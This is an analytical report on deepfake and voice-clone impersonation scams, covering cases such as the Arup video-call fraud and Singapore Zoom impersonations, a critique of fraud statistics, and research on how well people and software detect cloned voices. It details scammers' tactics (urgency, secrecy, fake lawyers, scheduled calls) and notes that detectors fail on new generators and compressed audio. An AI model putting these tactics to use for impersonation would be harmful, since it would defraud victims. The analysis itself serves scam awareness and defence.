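In the best-known case of scammers impersonating colleagues, the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Fortune (2024) reports that an employee in the firm's Hong Kong office joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other staff.

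The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, sets out the police's reconstruction of the scam without naming the firm. The employee received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer (CFO) of the head office in Britain, who invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. According to the employee's account in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended the call in a hurry.

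The police believe that the criminals made the conference in advance from video clips and recordings of the CFO that they found online. The fake CFO ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. This way, the criminals avoided the main difficulty of impersonating someone live, which is answering questions. The employee, who had been suspicious at first, made 15 transfers to five local accounts.

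The police gave their explanation after an investigation, so it is more than a victim's impression, but the government's reply does not include the evidence behind it. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, he suggests the term "technology-enhanced social engineering".

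The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a similar case in Singapore in March 2025. On 24 March, someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and told him to join a video conference about a restructuring. A supposed lawyer phoned to stress confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

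The conference was scheduled for 26 March, but on the 25th the scammers told him it would be held that same day, which gave him less time to ask anyone about it. On Zoom he saw what appeared to be the chief executive and others. On the 26th he sent more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to a corporate account in Singapore that the scammers controlled. They moved more than US$494,000 of it to Hong Kong.

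### What made recovery possible

When the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March, the finance director realised he had been scammed. He alerted HSBC, which immediately told the Anti-Scam Centre of the Singapore police. The centre traced the money and contacted its counterpart in Hong Kong. On 28 March the Hong Kong police withheld the full amount that had arrived there, and the Singapore police seized the roughly US$5,000 left in the first account.

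Two days after the payment, most of the money was still in bank accounts. It had followed a fairly simple route, and the police on both sides already had a channel for such requests through FRONTIER+, a network of anti-scam centres that Singapore, Hong Kong and five other jurisdictions had set up in October 2024.

The network did not exist at the time of the Arup fraud, but its absence can't fully explain the difference. Arup's employee paid into accounts in Hong Kong, so the local police would not at first have needed help from abroad to freeze the money. But they received the report only on 29 January 2024, after all 15 transfers (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). In June the government still put the loss at about HK$200 million and mentioned no recovery.

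The false chairman's scam of April 2026 falls between these two outcomes. The chief executive discovered it four days after the first transfers. The police seized US$9.7 million in Singapore, and the authorities seized more than US$11.1 million in Hong Kong, from bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Together, these seizures make up a little over half of the total. Three cases are too few to measure the effect of delay, but they are consistent with the police recovering more when they learn of a scam sooner.

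Luck also helped in 2025. If the scammers had been satisfied with the first payment, the finance director might not have noticed for weeks.

### An online relationship

A fraud ring in Hong Kong took HK$360 million (about US$46 million) from men it courted online. According to The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024), its members worked from an industrial unit of about 4,000 square feet and used AI on video calls to replace their faces with those of attractive women. They then persuaded the men to invest in cryptocurrencies on trading platforms that the ring had set up with the help of university graduates it had recruited. The victims came from Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore.

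Unlike a call about bail, this scam doesn't need an emergency. The scammers benefit from taking their time, because a longer relationship gives the victim more reason to trust the woman. Unlike someone who sends bail money, the victim thinks the money he puts into the false platform is still his, so he may keep paying until he tries to withdraw it.

The video call removes the obvious doubt raised by a woman who never shows her face. For this the ring did need software that worked live, but its copy of the woman did not have to be very accurate, because the victims had never met her and could not notice that her smile was wrong.

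AI may save more labour in romance scams than in the others, since courtship takes a lot of conversation. INTERPOL notes in *Forged Realities* that scammers can use automated personas to keep up a relationship with little human supervision. It is describing what is possible, though, and the Hong Kong ring employed many people.

The evidence for face-swapping comes from the police, who announced it with 27 arrests. This is better evidence than a victim's memory of a call, because officers who have caught the operators can examine their equipment. However, the US$46 million is the ring's total, and nobody knows how much the men would have paid without the video calls.

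### A police officer on a video call

In Japan, scammers pose as police officers, whom their victims have usually never met. In News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams*, published in September 2026, a woman in her thirties from the Kansai region describes a call she received in June. A man calling himself Sato, from the Aichi police, told her that officers had linked one of her bank cards to a crime and suspected her.

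The call then switched to video. A second man, "Inoue", held up what looked like a police identity card and began to question her. He forbade her to discuss the investigation with her family, friends, colleagues or neighbours, and discouraged her from consulting a lawyer when she asked about one. After more than an hour, she became suspicious because the men kept trying to get personal information, and she ended the call without losing any money.

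"Inoue" did not have to resemble anyone she knew. His identity card and manner made him pass as an officer, and an actor could have supplied both without AI. AI might still help the criminal by hiding his real face in case the victim records the call and gives the video to the police. It could also let him use a real officer's face, as gangs in Thailand did in 2022, in case the victim looks up the name.

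The Osaka police have released part of a video call from another scam of this kind, which News On Japan links to August. Investigators suspect that the officer in this call was a different person whose appearance the scammers had generated or altered with AI. In a demonstration supervised by the security company Trend Micro, software put a television announcer's face on another man and reproduced the blinking and mouth movements in real time. This shows that the technique is possible, but not that the scammers used it.

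### Proof that criminals used AI

The strongest published evidence comes from a Singapore scam in which criminals posed as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The victim received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet. Mothership (2026) reports that he then received an email requesting urgent funding related to the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. Attached was a letter of guarantee, apparently signed by Wong, that promised repayment within 15 business days. The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom meeting with what appeared to be Wong, Singapore's president and several foreign officials. Afterwards, a fake lawyer persuaded him to pay, and he sent at least S$4.9 million.

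The police obtained footage of the meeting. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists signs that the meeting was fake. The speech did not match the speakers' lip movements, and all of it came through a single account. The background was distorted, and a partly hidden Zoom logo did not line up with the foreground.

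The first two signs show that someone had added new speech to old video, which is possible without AI. The distorted picture is more direct evidence of AI. Wong's closing remarks also acknowledged the victim's attendance, which the real Wong never did, so the voice must have come from a clone or a skilled mimic. Together these details make a good case for AI, and the police released footage for others to examine. The police also say that only some portions of the meeting were deepfakes.

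In the 2025 case, by contrast, the Singapore police state that the scammers used deepfake technology but don't explain how they know. A few weeks earlier, they and two other agencies had written in a general warning that criminals "allegedly" used AI in scams of this type (reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Police & Cyber Security Agency Issue Alert on Scams*, 2025). Details can also change when others retell a case. INTERPOL's *Forged Realities* says the criminals used deepfakes to impersonate both the chief executive and the lawyer, but the police statement mentions deepfakes only for the video conference. The scammer posing as the lawyer may have spoken by phone without using a deepfake.

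Scams that did involve AI may also go unrecognised as AI scams. The impostor who obtained US$36.3 million by posing as a chairman could have used a cloned voice, or he could have relied on a confident manner and a poor connection. Victims who do not suspect that a voice was cloned have no reason to report it, and police can trace the money without finding out how the voice was produced.

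## How common these scams are and what the figures count

INTERPOL launched its campaign on the premise that deepfake crime, once mainly a threat to public figures, increasingly reaches private citizens. Testing this would require counting the private citizens whom deepfake scams reached in two different years, using the same method. Nobody appears to have published such a count. The available figures either cover a broader category, such as all fraud, or measure something else, such as attempts to open bank accounts with a fake face.

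### The $442 billion

The largest of these figures, $442 billion, is for worldwide losses in 2025 to fraud of every kind, with or without AI. It comes from INTERPOL's Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment, published in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, the assessment attributes the total to "one estimate" and warns that under-reporting makes the cost of fraud hard to work out. Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) gives the figure as fact and soon moves on to AI systems that run whole frauds by themselves, so a reader could easily conclude that AI fraud costs $442 billion a year.

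The estimate probably comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an organisation that surveys the public about scams. Feedzai's *5 Key Takeaways from the GASA Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) gives the same total, from the Alliance's survey of 46,000 adults in 42 countries. The Alliance asked about the previous 12 months and published the results on 7 October 2025, so the total includes part of 2024 and excludes the end of 2025. According to the Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), 23 per cent of adults had lost money, and shopping scams were the most common type. Because the survey covers individuals, it also excludes most losses by companies, such as Arup's.

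A year earlier, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2024) had put worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion. Losses are unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year, so much of the difference probably comes from how the Alliance made its estimates.

Such estimates are fragile because they depend on a small number of victims. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Measuring What Matters* sets out the method for its 2026 surveys:

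national loss = (victims in the sample / respondents) × adult population × average loss per victim

In France, 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost money, an average of €1,573 each. Scaling these results up to the adult population gives about 2.9 million victims and a total loss of roughly €4.6 billion. One more victim in the sample with a loss of €100,000 would have raised the national total by about half. The Alliance now asks people who report large losses to confirm the amount, and it usually discards losses greater than a household's annual income. It introduced these checks only after the survey that produced the $442 billion figure.

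### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

INTERPOL (2026) also announced in March, without naming a source, that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The figure appears to come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Burns Koven (2026), the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, had presented it in written testimony to a US Senate committee two months earlier.

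Cryptocurrency payments leave a record in a public ledger, the blockchain. Chainalysis used these records to find scams that had paid Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, other deepfake tools and language models. These scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without a visible payment to such a vendor.

Chainalysis therefore measured revenue, before subtracting what the scammers spent on software, staff and money laundering. INTERPOL claimed more than this when it used the word "profitable". The comparison also covers only scams that collect cryptocurrency, so it excludes Sharon Brightwell's box of cash and the bank transfers in the Arup case.

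The second group also includes scams that use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which the blockchain does not record. If AI does increase revenue, counting these scams in the second group would make the measured difference between the groups too small.

A more serious problem is that the figure is probably too large, because a gang that buys from a specialist vendor is likely to be bigger and better organised in the first place, and might take in more money even without AI. Other results in the same testimony suggest this. Scams that used ready-made phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Buying a batch of accounts is unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 238. Such purchases mainly indicate that the buyer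 is a professional, and buying AI tools may indicate the same.

Scams with links to AI vendors received about nine times as many transfers per day as the others (35.1 against 3.89), and their median daily revenue was also about nine times as high ($4,838 against $518). The typical payment was therefore probably about the same size, which suggests that AI may help scammers collect more payments rather than larger ones. This inference is rough because the transfer figures are averages and the revenue figures are medians.

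### INTERPOL's regional assessments

In August 2026, INTERPOL (2026) reported that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes in Africa, based on survey data from 36 African member countries. "Enabling" is a broad term that would presumably cover a phishing email polished by a chatbot. INTERPOL also describes the AI readiness of the region's police as alarmingly low, so it is doubtful that officers could tell whether criminals had used AI in more than half of their cases. The 55 per cent may reflect officers' impressions more than a count of case files.

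CNA reports that cybercrime makes up over 30 per cent of the crime that police record in most of the countries surveyed for INTERPOL's 2026 assessment of Asia and the South Pacific. This figure is not a measure of AI crime, because it includes cybercrime that does not involve AI. The share can also rise because burglary falls or because police make online fraud easier to report.

### The FBI's count of AI complaints

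People report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which began counting complaints related to AI in 2025. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 per cent of about a million complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

Shadow AI Watch quotes the FBI as telling The Register, a technology news site, that the bureau identifies these complaints from complainants' statements and keywords, and that the real number could be higher. The count therefore leaves out victims who never suspected AI, but it can include people who wrongly blame a cloned voice, because a complaint needs no forensic evidence.

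"AI-related" also covers much more than deepfakes, including chatbots that write messages to victims. The table shows four of the crime types most relevant to impersonation, with shares and averages calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
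| Investment scams | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | $40,000 | $21,000 |

The three situations in INTERPOL's campaign belong mainly to two of these types. The false colleague is a form of business email compromise. The FBI puts both the online partner and the relative in distress under romance and confidence scams. Together, the two types account for 761 AI-related complaints and $49 million in losses, about 5.5 per cent of all AI-related losses.

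Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71 per cent, of the AI scam losses in the American count. The FBI says these scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake endorsements by celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures. Because the faked endorser is usually well known, the costliest AI scams in the count look more like the old Lee Hsien Loong deepfake than like a call from a grandson. Romance scams can also lead to false investments, as they did for the victims of the Hong Kong ring, so some of the $632 million may have started with a romance.

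The FBI also reports losses of more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a relative seems to be in trouble. It is unclear whether this figure covers only cases with a suspected voice clone.

These figures partly test the claim about profitability. The average loss in AI-related complaints was almost twice the average for all complaints, largely because so many of the AI-related ones were about investments. Among investment scams alone, AI-related losses were only about 1.2 times the average, and among romance and confidence scams they were below average. The FBI counts losses per complaint and Chainalysis counts revenue per operation, so both could be right if AI helps gangs reach more people. But the FBI figures give no sign that each victim loses 4.5 times as much.

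The FBI infers that many victims of investment scams do not realise AI was involved, because losses from all investment scams exceeded $8 billion. That may be true, but the gap between this total and the losses reported as involving AI would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

Many victims also never complain to the FBI. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) estimates from a survey of more than 5,100 adults that 15 million Americans were victims of financial scams in 2025. The losses reported to the FBI are less than a third of Gallup's $68 billion, even though they include companies' losses. The pattern is similar in Asia, where the Global Anti-Scam Alliance surveyed 17,460 adults in 13 markets for 2026 and found that 9 per cent had lost money to scams, while only 4 per cent had reported a scam to the authorities.

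### Seven per cent and seven cases

INTERPOL's study *Forged Realities* repeats an identity-verification company's figure that deepfakes made up 7 per cent of fraud attempts worldwide in 2024. It also reports national counts that seem impossible to reconcile with that figure. The Philippines had seven synthetic media cases among 10,004 registered cybercrimes (0.07 per cent, a hundredth of the company's figure), Cambodia had three cases and Laos had none.

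Identity-verification companies check new customers for banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and other businesses. Typically, the customer photographs an identity document and then shows their face to the camera, and software compares the two. Criminals use deepfakes to pass this check under a false name. If a company reports a deepfake share of 7 per cent, it means that 7 per cent of the fraud attempts it detected were deepfakes.

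This kind of count includes failed attempts, and one criminal can make hundreds of them. It leaves out fakes that fooled the software and scam calls that use cloned voices, which don't go through the company's checks. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that cryptocurrency accounts for 88 per cent of all detected deepfake fraud. If that figure comes from similar checks, it may reflect which businesses check faces online more than where people lose money to deepfakes.

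The police count includes a case only if the victim realises that the face or voice was fake and reports it, and an officer then records the use of AI. The region's police have no separate category for AI use.

A made-up example shows how large the undercount could be. Suppose that 2 per cent of the Philippine cases, about 200, involved deepfakes. If one victim in five realised this, the police would hear about 40 deepfakes. If officers recorded the use of AI in one in six of those cases, about seven of the 200 would appear in the statistics.

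Under-reporting lowers the deepfake share of recorded cybercrime only if deepfake victims are less likely than others to report the crime, or to know what happened to them. If the victims of all cybercrimes are equally likely to stay silent, the number of deepfake cases and the total fall by the same proportion, and the share stays the same.

The company's figure could also be accurate. If it detected 100,000 fraud attempts, and 20 gangs had each used deepfakes in 350 of them, deepfakes would make up 7 per cent of the attempts, even if the software stopped every one and nobody lost any money.

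Neither figure is the rate of deepfake scams against private citizens. That rate would be the number of people such scams reached divided by the population. The study gives no denominator for the counts from Cambodia and Laos, and a police force without a category for an offence may record no cases, however often it happens.

### The claim that 77 per cent lost money

On the day INTERPOL launched its campaign, CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026) stated in its headline that 77 per cent had lost money to voice scams. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, presented this as a percentage of everyone who had received a cloned voice message. It credited the figure to a collection of statistics by another company, Bright Defense, and gave no date or sample size.

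The figure was more than three years old. It comes from *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report by McAfee, which sells online security products. A market research firm surveyed 7,054 adults online for McAfee between 13 and 19 April 2023, about 1,000 in each of seven countries. It asked whether they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. Ten per cent said they had, and another 15 per cent said someone they knew had.

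McAfee then states that 77 per cent of "all victims" lost money, but its report does not include the question about losses or the number of people who answered it. Elsewhere, the report uses "victim" for anyone who said such a scam had happened to them. If "all victims" has the same meaning, about 540 of roughly 700 victims lost money.

The American results show why this is hard to believe. Fourteen per cent of American respondents said an AI voice scam had happened to them. If 77 per cent of them lost money, then almost 11 per cent of American adults had lost money to a cloned voice by April 2023. Gallup's estimate for scams of every kind in all of 2025 is 6 per cent. The periods differ because McAfee's question set no time limit, but McAfee also described voice-clone scams as a new threat it had observed in the first months of 2023.

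Respondents may have misjudged what happened to them. Someone who loses money has a strong reason to find out how the scam worked and will remember it. Someone who hangs up on a strange call may never think of it as an AI voice scam, and so answers no. People who lost money would then be overrepresented among those who answered yes. Other respondents may have counted calls from impostors who didn't use AI.

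McAfee's surveys often find that a high share of scam targets lost money. In *The State of the Scamiverse 2025* (2025), 87 per cent of people targeted by any kind of scam said they had lost money. By contrast, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 2026 survey in Asia found that 71 per cent of adults had encountered a scam and 9 per cent had lost money, which is at most about one in eight of those who encountered one.

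### Whether the threat is growing

Checking INTERPOL's word "increasingly" requires figures from more than one year, and there are few. In McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse* (2026), one in ten Americans surveyed said they had experienced a voice-clone scam, down from 14 per cent in 2023, even though the newer figure includes imitations of celebrities. The questions may have differed, and both surveys relied on people recognising a clone, so the figures are poor evidence of a decline, but they don't show a rise either.

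The FBI did not use its AI label before 2025, so it has no earlier year for comparison. *Forged Realities* cites a 245 per cent rise in deepfakes in 2024, a figure from the same company as the 7 per cent. If the company gained customers or improved its software that year, it would have detected more deepfakes even if criminals had made no more of them. These figures therefore do not establish how fast the threat is growing, but the campaign's premise remains plausible because the tools have become cheap and private individuals have been victims in documented cases.

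INTERPOL's Neal Jetton says AI mainly increases the scale of existing crimes. The Chainalysis data fit that view, since scams with links to AI vendors received many more payments of roughly the usual size. The FBI's figures are less useful for testing it, because the FBI adds its AI label to existing crime types and would have no category for a new one.

INTERPOL goes a little further than Jetton, claiming in its own study that synthetic media has also created new threats. Its example is the use of AI to write malicious code. Malicious code is much older than generative AI, but people without technical training can now produce it. Whether that makes it a new crime depends largely on the definition used.

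## Whether people or software can spot a copy

Counts of deepfake scams miss the victims who never notice that a voice or face is fake. If Yasuhira is right that AI is erasing the tell-tale signs of a scam, there will be more such victims. But AI does not affect every kind of sign equally. A message may contain errors, such as bad spelling or an outdated logo. The sound or picture may have flaws, such as a flat voice or lips that don't match the words. The request may also be odd, such as a demand for haste, secrecy or an unusual form of payment.

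### Errors in the message

Yasuhira's examples are all errors in the message, and the evidence supports him on these. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 people received phishing emails. An AI tool looked up recipients online and wrote personalised messages without human help. These emails had a click-through rate of 54 per cent, the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for control emails.

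Since the AI only matched the experts, it gives a skilled con artist little except time, but it helps a criminal who writes poor English much more. Some errors outside the writing also remain. A language model can write a perfect email from a supplier but can't send it from the supplier's real address. The trading firm that paid into a false account in Oman could still have noticed the two swapped letters in the email address.

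### Clones and real voices

Flaws in a voice are harder to judge. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with a commercial service and ran two listening tests.

In one test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83 per cent of the time. The figure was 100 per cent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 per cent for two people with similar voices. A clone is therefore much more likely than a similar-sounding stranger to be mistaken for the speaker, at least by listeners who have just heard the real voice.

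In the other test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Researchers often combine two such results into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of real voices that listeners call human, *F* is the share of clones that they call human, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If listeners can't tell clones from real voices, d′ is 0, however suspicious or trusting they are. If they correctly identify 84 per cent of each, d′ is about 2. The averages from Barrington and colleagues give a d′ of roughly 0.7.

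In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and a clone of each. They called 62 per cent of the real voices and 58 per cent of the clones human. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fifty other listeners scored 0.13 in a second experiment. In a separate test, listeners found it easier to recognise artificial voices that did not copy anyone, calling 41 per cent of them human, against 81 per cent of real voices.

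The clips probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their recordings and regenerated any clones that had audible faults. A scammer can prepare a recorded message with the same care, but not a live reply. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, and voice cloning has improved since.

### Growing suspicion of real voices

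Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a larger test as an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about real speech and the output of 138 speech generators. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, close to the 72.9 per cent caught in a similar game in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 per cent.

Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of all speech, not worse at hearing flaws. But greater suspicion alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. The results imply that fakes were also harder to tell from real speech in the newer game, with d′ (a measure of how well listeners tell the two apart) falling from about 1.2 to 0.9. The two games used different fakes and probably different real recordings, so it is difficult to say how much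 listeners themselves have changed.

The players caught 61.3 per cent of fakes from commercial services, close to the result of Barrington and colleagues. The players' overall average was higher because they detected fakes made with older methods more often. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers and, according to Müller and Choong, found 55.5 per cent accuracy for deepfakes of all kinds and 62 per cent for audio. Such pooled results are limited in the same way, because they mix good and bad fakes, many from generators that few scammers would choose today.

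Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at spotting fake faces in still portraits. Accuracy on video ranges from slightly better than chance to over 80 per cent for political speeches. These results don't measure how well people would do on a live call, where face swapping still causes either visible faults or a delay.

Scam scripts make listeners warier, but no better at telling AI callers from human ones. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, studied 4,100 American adults, each of whom judged one recording or transcript. According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, listeners identified AI callers 70.3 per cent of the time. They recognised human callers only 24 to 46 per cent of the time. Listeners suspected most callers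 of being AI, whether the caller was AI or human.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged 16 short clips from scam calls, half of them artificial. On average they were right 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The exact figure means little because the study used only two human speakers and two artificial voices. Many listeners relied on pauses and filler words, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the humans and the AI. People who treat an "um" as proof of a human caller can make the same mistake on the phone.

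### Familiar voices and training

Most of these experiments used strangers' voices, and there is little evidence that people do better with a voice they have known for years, such as a grandson's. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which listeners correctly recognised a clone only 37 per cent of the time, although it imitated a professor they knew. They could also answer "no idea", so this is not necessarily worse than guessing, but it gives no sign that knowing the professor helped them.

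Familiarity with a voice seems to affect how people judge a clone of it. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones lower than or similar to the recordings on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. A relative may therefore feel something is slightly off without concluding that the voice is artificial.

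In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, even though they rated its quality differently from that of real speech.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the family emergency scam. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair and called the other from what appeared to be a trusted number. The familiar voice was highly persuasive. Fourteen participants are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that people who know each other well are not safe from the scam.

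Training helps a little at best. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found in *Warning* that listening to examples of fakes raised people's accuracy by less than 4 percentage points on average. In Müller and Choong's game, players' accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after 15, then levelled off. Players learned the right answer after every clip, which never happens with ordinary phone calls.

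In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave 30 people about 12 minutes of labelled examples of real and cloned speech. Sensitivity to the better clones rose only from 0.27 to 0.34, which could be chance. The listeners became more inclined to answer "AI", perhaps because two-thirds of the examples were artificial. Their brain responses began to differ between real and cloned speech, so longer or better training might work. But a short listening lesson in a public campaign could easily make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting clones.

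In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found that people were 62.2 per cent accurate in experiments that tried to improve detection. This was considerably higher than in other experiments, but they advise caution about its practical value.

### A frightening call

People in laboratory tests know that some of the voices are fake, and their only task is to pick them out. They usually hear clean recordings, and some can replay them. Someone who gets a call saying their daughter has been arrested has no such warning and is thinking about her. The phone line also removes detail that might expose a clone.

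Distraction alone may matter less than expected. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, and the task did not generally reduce their accuracy. Watching related news footage even improved it. But a memory task is a poor substitute for fear, and ethics committees are unlikely to approve a realistic test in which researchers tell parents that their child is in prison.

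Listeners on a real call can talk back, an advantage they don't have with a short clip. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and they suggest asking the caller open-ended questions. In the Florida scam, the handover to a "lawyer" prevented such questioning.

### What a suspicion is worth

If clones are rare, even a fairly good listener will mostly suspect real callers. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten urgent requests for money comes from a clone, and that a listener catches 60 per cent of clones but wrongly suspects 20 per cent of real callers. Out of 100 requests, the listener would suspect 6 clones and 18 real callers.

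Out of 1,000 such calls, 100 are clones and 900 are real. The listener suspects 60 of the clones and 180 of the real callers, so only 60 of the 240 suspicions, or 25 per cent, are right. The listener believes the other 760 callers, and 40 of those, about 5 per cent, are clones. In general:

share of suspicions that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Here *p* is the share of calls that come from clones, *c* is the share of clones the listener catches, and *w* is the share of real callers the listener wrongly suspects.

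Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues wrongly suspected 32.6 per cent of real voices, more than the assumed 20 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with the rates from that study, and also for ordinary calls, assuming that one in 10,000 is a clone. Nobody has measured the share of clones in either kind of call.

| Type of call | Listener's accuracy | Suspicions that are right | Clones among callers judged real |
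|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent money request (1 in 10 a clone) | Illustrative | 25% | 5% |
| Urgent money request (1 in 10 a clone) | Measured | 17% | 6% |
| Ordinary call (1 in 10,000 a clone) | Illustrative | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| Ordinary call (1 in 10,000 a clone) | Measured | 0.02% | 0.006% |

On ordinary calls, a listener with the measured rates would wrongly suspect about 5,400 real friends, relatives and colleagues for every clone they caught. On urgent requests, the more dangerous mistake is to trust a voice because it sounds real. The risk of a clone is 10 per cent before listening, and still about 6 per cent after the listener decides the voice is genuine.

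### The request itself

By the same arithmetic, the request is a better clue than the voice. A suspicious-sounding voice multiplies the odds of a clone by *c*/*w*, which is 3 in the illustration and about 1.9 with the measured rates. An urgent request for money multiplies the odds by more than 1,000 compared with an ordinary call, under the assumptions used here. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the request is still far more informative than the voice.

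AI does little to remove warning signs such as requests for money and secrecy. A language model can supply a better excuse for secrecy, but the scammer must still ask for money and keep the victim from checking.

In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, listeners rated callers less favourably when the script was a scam, as did people who only read the transcripts. Yet 36.1 per cent of those who heard a cloned "sister" in distress said they would or might comply, compared with 16.5 per cent across all the scams. People can evidently find a request suspicious and still feel unable to refuse it. Participants were responding to an imagined sister, so the share who would comply in a real emergency could be higher or lower.

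How persuasive people found the caller predicted compliance better than whether they thought the voice was human. The finding is partly circular, since someone inclined to pay will describe the caller as persuasive. Still, the result fits the researchers' advice that campaigns should teach people to recognise manipulation instead of artificial speech.

The request is also an imperfect sign. Real relatives have accidents and call from borrowed phones, and a romance scammer can wait months before mentioning money. So Yasuhira's claim holds for errors in the message and increasingly for flaws in the voice, but it is too strong if it means scams no longer have recognisable signs.

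### Detection software

Software detects fake speech better than people do, at least under good conditions. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their listeners was right 94.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 83.7 per cent on speech from generators built like language models, which are now common. Detectors learn the traces that known generators leave, and Müller and Choong warn that detectors often fail on generators missing from their training data. A company therefore has to keep updating its detector, and criminals can switch to a new generator before the company updates it.

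Compression causes further errors. Phone networks and messaging apps shrink sound with software called a codec, which discards detail that a detector may need. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector based on 36 measurements of the voice. Its equal error rate, at which the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged, rose from 9.5 per cent to 23.5 per cent under codec conditions that it had not been trained for.

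A version that used only four measurements, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, lost less accuracy when speech was compressed. But its error rate still rose from 17.0 per cent to 22.9 per cent, hardly better than the other version's on compressed speech. Larger neural detectors are more accurate than either version, but they also lose accuracy on compressed speech.

If one in ten urgent requests came from a clone, about half the alarms from a detector with a 9.5 per cent error rate would be correct. With a 23.5 per cent error rate, only 27 per cent of alarms would be correct, little better than for the illustrative listener. On ordinary calls, even the detector with the lower error rate would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for every correct one, so most people would soon switch it off.

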